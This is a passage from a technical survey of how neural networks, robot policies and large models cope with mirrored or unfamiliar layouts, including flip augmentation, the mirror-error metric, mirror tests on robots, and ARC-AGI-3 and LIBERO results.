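Other work suggests that the clues are often insufficient in the rest of the body too. *TotalSegmentator* (2022), which labels 104 structures in CT scans, removed mirroring from nnU-Net's training because the network otherwise failed to distinguish left from right structures. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024) and *VIBESegmentator* (2024) did the same for MRI scans. *Extending nnU-Net is all you need* (2022) instead corrected the output by relabeling pieces of kidney according to their position in the image.

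Left-right mirroring is much less risky when the answer does not name a side, or when the named side is swapped along with the picture. *MOO* (2026) studied how to recognize individual cows from pictures of their flanks. The coats are asymmetric, so a mirrored flank shows a pattern that the cow does not have on its other side, but results were very similar with and without flip augmentation. *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV* used eye movements to identify whether a balance disorder affected the left or the right ear. Adding mirrored recordings raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 91.6 to 94.0 per cent. The study describes its mirroring as anatomically informed, which presumably means that a mirrored left-ear case counted as a right-ear case.

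### Mirroring words and movements

Written instructions can name a side too. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a system that uses the written editing instruction to mark which part of a picture someone has edited. Its training program mirrored half of the pictures but left the instructions unchanged, so "the cup on the left" could refer to a cup that was now on the right. A check found words that name a side in 5.7 per cent of the instructions, so the instruction could contradict the picture in about 2.9 per cent of training examples. The corrected program does not mirror pictures whose instructions contain such words.

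For a robot, the movements have to be mirrored as well. *MirrorDuo* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mirrors the camera images, the arm's state and its movements together. Seven numbers describe each movement of the gripper: three shifts, three turns, and its opening or closing. When directions are measured from the camera, mirroring changes the sign of the sideways shift and of the two turns that are not about the left-right axis. The other four numbers stay the same. *Green-VLA* (2026), a policy for humanoid robots, also requires swapping the two wrist cameras, the movements of the two arms, and the words "left" and "right" in the instruction.

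Zhuang and colleagues tested their method in simulation with 200 demonstrations from one side of the table, then put the objects in the mirrored arrangement on the other side. The results table shows the success rate for one kind of policy, which generates movements from random noise.

| Training | Square task, original side | Square task, mirrored side | Coffee task, original side | Coffee task, mirrored side |
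|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored copies | 86 | 46 | 66 | 21 |
| Mirrored copies and varied images | 83 | 79 | 66 | 35 |
| The same, with image layers trained on ImageNet | 95 | 93 | 62 | 33 |

Mirrored demonstrations can teach a robot to work on a side where nobody demonstrated the task, but the robot is not symmetrical. Its wrist sticks out to the right, but in the mirrored images it sticks out to the left, so the policy trains on images of a robot that doesn't exist. Measures that make a policy less sensitive to irrelevant details in the images closed almost the whole gap in the Square task, which suggests that this mismatch caused much of it. They helped less in the Coffee task. Moving the camera back, so that it also showed the asymmetric elbow and shoulder, made transfer to the other side considerably harder.

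Zhuang and colleagues also built the symmetry into the network, designing a policy in which each step of the calculation respects reflection. Without mirrored demonstrations, this policy still failed every attempt on the mirrored side in both tasks. The researchers attribute the failures to the fresh random noise that enters at every step, which does not come in mirrored pairs.

### Slow balls that turn back

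Mirrored examples can mislead a network even when they are all correct. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated clips of a ball moving horizontally at constant speed. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest.

In this experiment, the balls in the training clips moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 in the simulator's units. One model learned only from balls moving left to right. Another also learned from mirrored clips, in which the balls move right to left. Kang and colleagues then tested both models on slower balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 2.5.

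The model without mirrored clips always continued the movement to the right, but tended to make the ball too fast. The model with mirrored clips occasionally made a slow ball reverse direction just after the three given frames. Kang and colleagues give no rate for these reversals, so the experiment shows that flip augmentation can cause them but not how often. They trained their models from scratch on very simple scenes, though *The Flip Test* (2026) reports that current video models also rarely succeed when a small change to the first frame reverses the outcome.

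The symmetry is valid here, since a ball can roll left as well as right. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model imitates the most similar training clip, which for a slow ball may show the ball moving the other way. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, but a slow ball hardly moves in the first three frames, so those frames may resemble the start of either clip.

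Another experiment in the same study points to a related explanation. When the training speeds lay between 1.0 and 1.25 or between 3.75 and 4.0, the model tended to push speeds in the gap towards one end or the other. Mirroring creates a similar gap. Slow balls, which would otherwise lie below the range of training velocities, now lie between balls moving left at 2.5 or more and balls moving right at 2.5 or more. A model that pushes a slow ball's velocity towards the wrong end of this gap reverses the ball's direction. Predictions in the earlier experiment improved when the training data covered part of the gap, but mirroring cannot fill the gap here because a mirrored ball moves as fast as the original.

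## Testing networks with mirrored and symmetric scenes

Researchers can also mirror layouts after training to check whether a network's answers are consistent. Suppose the network for the flag boards has learned to go to the top-left block. The piece then ends in that block on both a new board and its mirror image. The flag cannot be there on both boards, so at least one answer is wrong. Researchers can tell this without knowing where the flag is.

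In many spatial tasks, the right answer to a mirrored layout is the mirror image of the right answer to the original. If g(x) is the right answer to layout x and T is the reflection, then

g(T(x)) = T(g(x))

A network that answers correctly for both layouts must satisfy the same equation. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it also works on photographs and other unstructured data without labels.

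### Mirror error

In *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, Yang and Patras (2015) turned this idea into a measurement, the *mirror error*, for programs that locate parts of a body or face in a photograph. They calculate it as follows.

1. Run the program on the photograph and record where it places each of K points, such as the left wrist.
2. Run it on the mirrored photograph.
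3. Reflect the second set of points back by replacing each horizontal position x with w − x, where w is the width of the picture. Also swap the names of left and right parts, because a left wrist looks like a right wrist in the mirrored photograph.
4. Measure the distance between the two positions of each point and take the average.

With p_k for the position of point k in the original and p′_k for its reflected-back position, the mirror error is

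e = (1/K) Σ ‖p_k − p′_k‖

Yang and Patras divide the result by the size of the body or face, so that people close to the camera don't count for more.

Suppose a program places the left wrist 30 pixels from the left edge of a picture 100 pixels wide. In the mirrored picture, it places the right wrist at 64 pixels. Reflecting that position back puts the left wrist at 36 pixels. If the heights agree, the mirror error for this wrist is 6 pixels.

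The distance between two answers cannot be greater than the sum of their distances from the true position. A mirror error of 6 pixels therefore means at least one answer is wrong by 3 pixels or more. Both answers can still be wrong when the mirror error is zero, because the program may have made the same mistake twice, once in each direction.

### Equal averages, different answers

Yang and Patras tested two programs that locate body joints and four that locate points on faces, all six trained with flip augmentation. On 1,000 photographs of people doing sports, one body-joint program placed 55.6 per cent of joints correctly in the originals and 56.0 per cent in the mirrored copies. The other placed 61.6 and 61.4 per cent correctly. From these averages alone, the programs appear to treat left and right alike.

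The two programs' answers for individual photographs were much less consistent. For wrists, the mirror error was about 18 per cent of body size with one program and 20 per cent with the other, or roughly 30 centimetres on a standing adult.

Photographs with a large mirror error also tended to have a large true error. The correlation was about 0.6 to 0.7 for bodies and 0.64 to 0.74 for faces. For each face program, Yang and Patras picked the 150 of 689 photographs with the largest mirror error. More than 70 per cent of these were also among the 150 with the largest true error, compared with 22 per cent expected by chance.

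They also used the mirror error to improve one of the face programs, which starts from rough guesses and sometimes gets stuck. The program already had a rule for deciding when to start again, but only 25 per cent of the results it rejected were bad. When they rejected results with a large mirror error instead, 65 per cent of the rejected results were bad. Each rule caught 63 per cent of all the bad results.

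None of the six programs was a neural network, so neural networks trained with flip augmentation may not show the same inconsistency. A network could also have a mirror error of zero on mazes it cannot solve. This would happen if it exactly followed dead-end filling, the method that DT-Net learned approximately. Dead-end filling gives a wrong answer on a maze with a loop, and because it treats left and right the same, it gives the mirror image of that answer on the mirrored maze.

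### Faces that change identity

A network that identifies the person in a photograph should give the same name when the photograph is mirrored. Bhattacharya, Mattheakis and Protopapas (2021), in *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks*, tested this with small convolutional networks that had to recognise 15 people in 165 photographs. Their measure, *flip violation*, is the percentage of photographs for which the network's answer changes after mirroring.

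| Network | Training photographs | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40.8 | 48.9 |
| Plain, with flip augmentation | 14.2 | 31.1 |
| Built to respect the symmetry | 0 | 0 |

Flip augmentation helped, but the network still changed its answer for more than 10 per cent of its training photographs when they were flipped. This is probably because augmentation rewards a correct answer to each copy separately, without comparing the two answers. The validation figures are rough because the set was small. The percentages fit a set of 45 photographs, in which case 31.1 per cent would be 14 of them.

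The network in the bottom row is symmetric because of its first layer, which applies each filter F to the photograph x and to its mirror image T(x) and adds the results:

h(x) = σ(F ∗ x) + σ(F ∗ T(x))

Here ∗ means applying the filter across the photograph, and σ is a simple function of each resulting number. Mirroring the photograph swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same. All later layers then receive the same input, so the answer cannot change.

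This consistency did not make the network more accurate. It named 77.8 per cent of the validation faces correctly, the same as the plain network without augmentation. On a larger collection with 38 people, it scored 93.9 per cent, lower than the plain network's 96.0 per cent. A network that gave everyone the same name would also have a flip violation of zero.

### Symmetry in networks that control movement

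A network with a first layer of this kind also cannot tell a left hand from a right one. It would be useless for a robot that has to reach left or right depending on where a cup is.

The symmetric policy of Zhuang and colleagues succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts at the Square task on the original side but, without mirrored demonstrations, failed every attempt on the mirrored side. We doubt that random noise fully explains this difference. A pattern of noise and its mirror image are equally likely, so over many attempts an exactly symmetric policy should do equally well on a scene and its exact mirror image.

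The test scenes were not exact mirror images because the robot is not symmetrical. The policy may not have been quite symmetric either. Adding mirrored demonstrations raised its success on the mirrored side to 54 per cent, but these demonstrations contain no new information for a symmetric policy.

### When the two answers should differ

A mismatch between the network's answers to a scene and its mirror image proves an error only if mirroring the layout also mirrors the right answer. This isn't the case when the network has to read text, since a mirrored "b" is a "d".

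Tools and parts made for one hand or one direction cause a similar problem. An ordinary screw tightens clockwise but appears to tighten anticlockwise in a mirrored video, so a robot that copied the movement in the video would loosen a real screw.

Rules can also depend on direction. In chess, pawns only move forward, so turning the board upside down makes them move the wrong way unless you also swap the colours. A left-right reflection preserves the pawns' direction but breaks castling, a joint move of king and rook that works differently on the two sides of the board. The left-right test is valid if neither player can still castle.

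Mirroring a scene with one-way streets is a valid test if the network's input includes the map, because mirroring also reverses the arrows that point left or right. The test doesn't work for the taxi networks, which had to learn a fixed map of Manhattan, because a mirrored route would include streets that don't exist.

A flip test does not require a symmetric layout. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider a large public collection of photographs unsuitable for their method because classes such as "cloud" and "sea" have no consistent symmetry. That requirement seems too strict for a flip test, since the mirror image of a cloud is still a cloud. Yang and Patras applied their measure to people in varied poses.

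Even in a suitable task, two different answers can both be right. A maze with a loop may have two equally short routes, and a network may draw one in the original maze and the other in the mirrored maze. A policy that uses random noise may also move differently each time it sees the same scene. Running it several times on the original scene shows how much its movements vary without mirroring. With photographs, traces left by the camera could also affect the answer.

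### Recognising symmetry across a gap

In *Symmetry perception by deep networks* (2021), Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the two halves of a single picture mirror each other. The study appeared in a journal in 2022 as *Recurrent connections facilitate symmetry perception in deep networks*.

Each picture is a grid of 20 by 20 squares in random shades of grey. In half of the pictures, the right side mirrors the left, and in the rest the two sides are unrelated. A plain grey band may separate the two sides. The band was 0 or 4 squares wide in the training pictures and 2, 6, 14, 16 or 18 squares wide in the test pictures. One further test used darker pictures with a band of 4. With a band of 18, only one column remains on each side, at opposite edges of the picture.

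The researchers took networks already trained to recognise objects in photographs and trained all their layers further on the grey pictures. Three of the networks reached perfect accuracy on new pictures with the training bands. They also did well with bands of 2 and 6 and on the darker pictures. But with bands of 14 or more, the accuracy of all the networks dropped by 20 to 50 per cent.

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the presence of the band. This cannot be the whole explanation, because half of the pictures with each band were symmetric, so the band alone did not indicate the answer. The researchers also compared the networks' internal values with those of several imaginary detectors. Most networks best matched a detector that recognises symmetry only when the band is narrow, which fits the test results better than reliance on the band's presence does.

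Ten people learned the same task from a few examples and made almost no mistakes. But they saw only pictures with a band of 4, so the study does not compare people and networks on wide bands.

A recurrent network made of three convolutional LSTMs, trained from random weights on 100,000 pictures with band widths of 0 and 4, was nearly perfect at every band width. A network with dilated convolutions, trained the same way, did worse on wide bands. A transformer also did worse on wide bands, but it had already learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a transformer could learn if all its layers were trained on this task.

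The recurrent network seems to have carried information across the picture step by step. When only one column on each side was informative, it needed fewer than 30 rounds if the columns were close to the middle and 50 if they were far apart. In symmetric pictures, its internal values stood out along the midline by the last round. Recurrence alone was not enough, since one of the object-recognition networks was also recurrent and did no better than the others.

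### From random squares to photographs

Sundaram and colleagues then took 1,200 crops from photographs and replaced the right half of each with a mirrored copy of the left half. The recurrent network, which had trained only on random squares, classified 97 per cent of them correctly. The transformer scored 89 per cent and the network with dilated convolutions 70 per cent.

The paper describes all 1,200 pictures as symmetric, so a network that always answered "symmetric" would have scored 100 per cent. The recurrent network clearly did not do that with the random squares, half of which were asymmetric. But the 97 per cent score does not show how often it would mistake an ordinary photograph for a symmetric one.

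All three networks did poorly on unaltered photographs, where even symmetric objects have uneven lighting and backgrounds. After training on such photographs, they classified 88 to 92 per cent of new ones correctly but no longer did well on the random squares. The recurrent network largely lost its advantage, so its earlier success depended on the training pictures as well as its design.

The symmetric photographs came from two collections made for symmetry research and the asymmetric ones from ImageNet, so a network could have learned to recognise the source instead of detecting symmetry. The researchers also made 24 variants of each photograph and appear to have split the data only afterwards. If so, the scores of 88 to 92 per cent are probably too high.

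### Robots in front of real mirrors

Placing a mirror beside a robot is a different test from mirroring the layout. In a mirrored layout, a cup on the left moves to the right, so the robot has to reach to the other side. Adding a mirror doesn't change the cup's position or the correct movement, but the cameras may show a second cup that the robot can't grasp.

In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a real robot arm with two policies, π0.5 and FastWAM. FastWAM is a type of policy that also learns to predict what the cameras will see next. The four tasks were putting produce in a basket, stacking blocks, turning over a bracket and inserting a cylinder in a holder. Each policy attempted each task ten times per condition, making 40 attempts per condition. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

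| Policy | No mirror | Upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| FastWAM | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Neither policy stacked the blocks with the mirrored tabletop, although each had succeeded in eight of ten attempts without a mirror. The differences in the table are large for 40 attempts, but those between single tasks are based on only ten.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle. To separate the effect of the reflection from that of the obstacle, Liu and colleagues replaced the mirrors with matte panels of the same shape. They tested the panels only in simulation, with two other policies, WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5, and 120 attempts per condition. They report how often an attempt failed only with the mirror and how often it failed only with the panel. These counts and the main results give the following success rates for the panels, assuming that both use the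 same mirror attempts.

| Policy | No mirror | Panel (calculated) | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one surface | 68 | 26 | 22 |
| WALL-OSS, two surfaces | 68 | 34 | 15 |
| Awomo-0.5, one surface | 61 | 23 | 16 |
| Awomo-0.5, two surfaces | 61 | 39 | 7 |

Most of the loss with one upright mirror also occurred with a plain panel. Reflections mattered more with two mirrors, accounting for about 19 of the 53 points WALL-OSS lost and 33 of the 54 Awomo-0.5 lost. Liu and colleagues stress that 50 to 88 per cent of the failures specific to mirrors happened without the robot touching the mirror or panel. That is good evidence that reflections can cause failures, but these failures were only 8 to 34 of the 120 attempts in each comparison. Without a panel test on the real arm, we can't tell how much of its loss with the upright mirror came from reflections.

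The mirrored tabletop gives clearer evidence because, in the simulation, it changes only how the table looks and adds no obstacle. But no test used an unfamiliar, non-reflective tabletop, so some of the loss may come from the unusual surface rather than the reflections.

### Signs of reaching for a reflection

Liu and colleagues also examined how the simulated robots failed. On the mirrored tabletop, a policy called VPP2 closed and lifted its gripper without the target object in 95.6 per cent of attempts at three tasks. It never did this on the ordinary table, where its success rate was 97.8 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent on the mirrored one. An empty grasp shows that the policy got the object's position wrong, but not that it was aiming at the reflection.

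Contact with upright mirrors is more suggestive. The researchers looked at attempts that failed only with two mirrors and in which the robot touched both the mirrors and the panels. Awomo-0.5 spent 6.8 times as much of its time touching the mirrors as touching the panels, and WALL-OSS spent 1.9 times as much. A robot that kept reaching for an object behind the glass would behave like this, but the figures come from only seven attempts for Awomo-0.5 and six for WALL-OSS.

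In another experiment, the robot had to push a T-shaped object away from a mirror. The object was touching the mirror, so it and its reflection looked like one shape. In two of three arrangements, VPP2 failed all five attempts from a fixed starting position. When the researchers let the robot's arm pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded every time, so the mirror had evidently blocked the arm's movements.

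GPT-6 Astra performed better. It uses camera images to choose a position, calls a tool that moves the arm there, then checks new images. It distinguished the T from its reflection in all 15 attempts, often by changing its approach after hitting the mirror. Across eight tasks, its success rate fell 17.5 percentage points, from 65 per cent without a mirror to 47.5 per cent with a mirrored tabletop, with 40 attempts in each condition. The other four policies lost between 43 and 63 points in the same comparison.

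In their last test, Liu and colleagues hid the objects from the main camera so it showed only their reflections, although the wrist cameras still showed some objects directly. The robot had to cover blocks with cups and uncover them in a given order. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 touched a cup in at most 27 per cent of attempts and never completed the task. Astra touched a cup every time but completed the task only once in five attempts. Telling the policies that the camera showed a mirror did not reliably help.

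## Large general-purpose models on unfamiliar layouts

Most of the networks trained on mazes, chess positions or robot demonstrations got their data from a single source each, and they failed on what that source left out. A large general-purpose model trains on text, pictures or video from a huge number of sources, so fewer layouts may be unfamiliar to it. GPT-6 Astra's performance dropped much less in front of mirrors than the robot policies' did, which is consistent with this. The rest of the evidence is mixed. It also dates quickly, because a model that failed in 2025 may have had several successors by late 2026.

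### Reflecting an X on a grid of text

Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, gave language models square grids of dots written as text, with one X in each grid. The model had to reflect the X across the horizontal or vertical centre line and give its new coordinates. In an easier task, it only had to name the quarter of the grid that contained the X. The reflection grids ranged from 2 by 2 to 200 by 200 cells, and the grids in the easier task went up to 300 by 300. Each model had ten attempts per setting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the five smallest and five largest grids.

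| Model | Reflection, small | Reflection, large | Quarter, small | Quarter, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 | 80 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 0 | 86 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62 | 0 | 98 | 61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 70 | 0 | 98 | 58 |

Newer models have superseded all of these, so the zeros are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the reasons for the failures are still useful.

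The reflection itself takes only one subtraction. Bai and colleagues checked whether each answer was correct for the position where the model believed the X to be. Both versions of Claude always calculated correctly from that position, so their errors came from misreading the grid. The OpenAI models also made calculation errors, with only 20 per cent of calculations correct on some grids.

Misreading also explains why performance fell less on the easier task. A model that reads the X one column too far to the right gives a wrong reflection but usually still names the correct quarter.

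Language models receive text in chunks called tokens. In these grids, each dot formed a token with the space after it, at least for the OpenAI models, whose division into tokens is public. A model may have to count a hundred or more identical tokens to find the column of an X in a wide row. When Bai and colleagues wrote the same layouts without the spaces, long runs of dots merged into single tokens, and the models named the correct quarter more often. When they also drew in the centre lines, Claude was right almost every time and the OpenAI models about 80 per cent of the time.

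Unlike DT-Net, whose method could not handle loops, Claude had the correct method and applied it to the wrong cell.

Models also had difficulty with pictures that required exact reading. In *SPHINX*, Alam, Chae and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 kinds of program-generated visual puzzle, with 100 puzzles of each kind. GPT-5, since superseded by newer models, answered 51.1 per cent correctly, compared with 75.8 per cent for people. It came closest to people, or beat them, on five tasks, including identifying the mirror symmetry of an image. It fell furthest behind on tasks such as measuring a line on a tiling and counting the cells that differ between two coloured boards.

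### Two frames with opposite outcomes

Video models did badly on *The Flip Test*, a November 2026 test that uses pairs of frames with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a 20-centimetre cube sits near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one frame, so the cube stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the other, so it falls. The model receives one frame at a time, with a description that names both outcomes, and generates a video of what happens next. It passes only if both videos show the right outcome, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by guessing.

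Eleven models attempted 150 simulated pairs and 150 realistic pairs. Most of the realistic pairs were edited photographs or synthetic stills. No model passed more than 5.3 per cent of the simulated pairs. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 had the highest pass rate on the realistic pairs, at 31.3 per cent.

A model fails a pair if it shows the same outcome for both frames, so a model that nearly always does this can score below the level of guessing. The models did this in 89 per cent of simulated pairs with clear videos. A video also counted as wrong if it was unclear or if the two programs that judged the videos disagreed, but this doesn't explain the low scores. With such pairs left out, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 passed 8 of 112, or 7 per cent. When the eleven models did show different outcomes, the outcomes were the right way round in 60 simulated pairs and the wrong way round in 42, which is not much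 better than chance.

A further test used four evenly spaced positions of the object, with the tipping point between the second and third. The video models changed their prediction about as often between adjacent positions with the same outcome as across the tipping point. The vision-language model Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer 61 per cent of the time across the tipping point and 15 per cent of the time between adjacent positions with the same outcome.

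### Reading, deciding and drawing

A video model has to read the cube's position, predict the outcome and draw it. To separate these steps, the researchers stated the correct outcome in the prompt, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's average over both kinds of pair rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent. The increase is slightly overstated because only one program judged the new videos, but it shows that the model can often draw an outcome that it fails to predict.

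To study the other two steps, they used another such model, Gemini 4 Argon. When it answered directly, it passed 87.3 per cent of the realistic pairs. On 480 simulated frames at various distances from the tipping point, it was right 74.2 per cent of the time, but only 38 per cent at the positions closest to that point. When it could write code to measure the picture, it made only three errors on these frames. Adding a physics simulation to the measurements changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases. Its errors therefore came from imprecise reading of the picture rather than from a lack of physics knowledge. The video models' problem seems more basic, since their predictions hardly changed even when the object was far from the tipping point.

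These results show that very broad training doesn't guarantee that a network uses an object's position, even when that position decides the outcome. On each simulated task, the video models that the researchers examined most closely tended to favour one outcome wherever the object was, much like the robot arm that reached for the usual place. The results don't count as a failure on unfamiliar layouts, though, since boxes on tables are common. The pairs are hard because the two frames look alike.

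### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence on unfamiliar layouts, and its results have changed greatly. It is a set of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. The model receives no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has published 25 games and tests models on other, unpublished ones.

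The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a completed level earns

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns only 1 per cent, so a low score can mean many wasted moves. The table shows the scores on unpublished games as percentages.

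| Time in 2026 | Model | Standard test software | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

ARC Prize's revised April paper gave the best score at the March release as 0.50 per cent. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores come from the same day. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The other software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

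OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported earlier that memory made a large difference. The official software at that time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and its oldest messages once the record grew too long. When GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and received a summary of older messages, its score on the published games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed the same effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, also accepted general settings of this kind as fair.

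Some of the low scores therefore came from forgetting, not from misreading the board or failing to reason about it. Astra's results support this. With the standard software, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on the reasoning-effort setting. When it kept its reasoning, it never scored below 96.7 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it would still be wrong to compare the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is a large improvement.

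Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when its reasoning was preserved. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze-like game, added others for guards and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A program that searches for routes can work in mazes with or without loops, so a model that writes one doesn't need to have seen both kinds. Claude Opus 5 had already written equations for reflections while playing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

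Other companies soon caught up. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These scores may depend on the providers' own context management, so they may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7. Smaller models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, older benchmarks with static puzzles, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. So a model can do very well on one kind of unfamiliar grid puzzle and badly on another.

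### New to whom?

The chess researchers could make sure their test positions were new by deleting positions like them from the training data. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-6 Astra or check what it trained on.

Keeping the games unpublished makes it much less likely that a model has memorised their solutions, but it doesn't rule out practice on similar games. An early version of ARC-AGI-3 appeared in summer 2025, so developers had a year to write games in the same format and train models on them. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did so. If it did, the hidden games would be more like new examples from a familiar generator than layouts of a new kind, and the 99.9 per cent result would be closer to in-distribution accuracy.

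Scores on known games can mislead. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game, with the help of software that people had written for it, and zero on an unfamiliar one. The strategies came from people, not from training, but they still failed to carry over. According to ARC Prize, the developer of an entry in the 2026 competition also said that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

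A newly generated puzzle may still be of a familiar kind. The program by Alam and colleagues can draw a mirror puzzle that no model has seen, but a model may have been trained on thousands of others, possibly made by the same program. When the researchers trained models on the program's puzzles, they held back five of the 25 kinds to test the models on kinds missing from that stage of training.

A high score doesn't show that a model has learned to handle unfamiliar layouts, and a low score is also ambiguous because a model can fail for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The 200-by-200 grids were probably rare in the language models' training data, but the models failed on them at least partly because they lost count.

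### Reasoning models that control robots

Researchers can at least control the last stage of training. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) did this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights that accepts text and images. Before each movement, the model looks at camera images, reasons in words and writes down how far the gripper should move and turn. Ordinary control software carries out the movement, and the model then sees the result. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated LIBERO tasks, without human demonstrations, using a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

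The table compares it with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations of the same tasks, and with two general-purpose models from OpenAI at their highest reasoning effort. The changed tests come from LIBERO-PRO, and the figures are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Original tasks | Objects' positions exchanged | New task in a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 20.8 | 0.75 |
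| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 74.4 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6 | not tested | not tested |

The trained Qwen model kept 77 per cent of its original success rate when objects swapped places, while π0.5 kept 21 per cent. RageVLA had done about as well as the Qwen model after training on demonstrations in thousands of layouts, but the Qwen model's training on LIBERO included no layouts with swapped objects.

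The gap in the last column is probably too large, because Tang and colleagues took π0.5's results from earlier work. In the re-run with the correct instruction, π0.5 scored 26 per cent, which is still less than half the trained model's score. π0.5 remained ahead on tests that changed only the wording of the instruction or the look of the objects.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. Reasoning clearly affects the success rate. At a low effort setting, the model wrote about a quarter as much before each movement, and its success on the original tasks fell from 74.4 to 21.9 per cent. It received the same kind of camera images at both settings, so the images were not the obstacle, although the model may also use reasoning to work out where things are. Tang and colleagues did not test low effort on the changed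 layouts. The two models also differ in size, original training and how they learned LIBERO, so the comparison can't show which difference explains why the Qwen model did not share π0.5's habit.

There are no results for the OpenAI models on changed layouts. It is also unclear whether the original LIBERO tasks were new to them, because LIBERO has been public since 2023 and their training may have included it. The Qwen model succeeded in only 1.6 per cent of attempts before it was trained on LIBERO, so its earlier training had not taught it to do these tasks.

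What the model learned there carried over unevenly. Its success rate on LIBERO's longer tasks rose from 0.4 to 39.0 per cent before it had trained on any of them. In another simulator with a two-armed robot, its success rate rose from 10.7 to 39.9 per cent at picking up objects, but only from 13.0 to 17.0 per cent at aligning blocks, an increase that could be due to chance. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts at similar tasks after training on LIBERO alone, and in 18 of 30 after further training on the two tasks in the second simulator.

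## How the generalisation boundary is measured

A network's *generalisation boundary* is the amount or kind of change in layout at which its accuracy falls below a stated level. For example, if a robot policy succeeds in at least half of its attempts until the target object has moved 16 centimetres, its boundary for that movement is 16 centimetres at the 50 per cent level. No network has just one boundary, because the result depends on what researchers change, how they score the answers and which level they choose.

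### Every training family against every test family

One way to look for a boundary is to train a separate network on each family of layouts and test every network on every family, as in the tests with Polar, Spiral and Digs curves. The results form a table with a row for each training family and a column for each test family.

Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) used this design with simulated concrete in *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*. Their networks receive a three-dimensional image of a block of cement paste containing stones and predict how much each point deforms when the whole block stretches or shears. The stones filled either 20 or 40 per cent of the block and were either compact or elongated, giving four kinds of block. The researchers trained one network on each kind and a fifth on all four. They stopped training when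 the average error reached 1 per cent of the deformation of the whole block.

Networks trained on blocks with 20 per cent stones had errors of 3.07 to 4.43 per cent on blocks with 40 per cent stones. Networks trained on the 40 per cent blocks had errors below 1.5 per cent on the 20 per cent blocks. Testing only one direction would have given a misleading picture of how well these networks transfer. The table also can't show where the errors begin to grow, because there were no blocks with between 20 and 40 per cent stones.

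The fifth network had errors of 0.52 to 0.98 per cent on the four kinds of block, which Fourel and colleagues take as evidence that varied training data helps. But it had trained on all four kinds, with four times as many blocks as each of the other networks, and for longer. Leaving one kind out of its training would have been a better test of whether variety helps with unfamiliar blocks.

### Changing one quantity in steps

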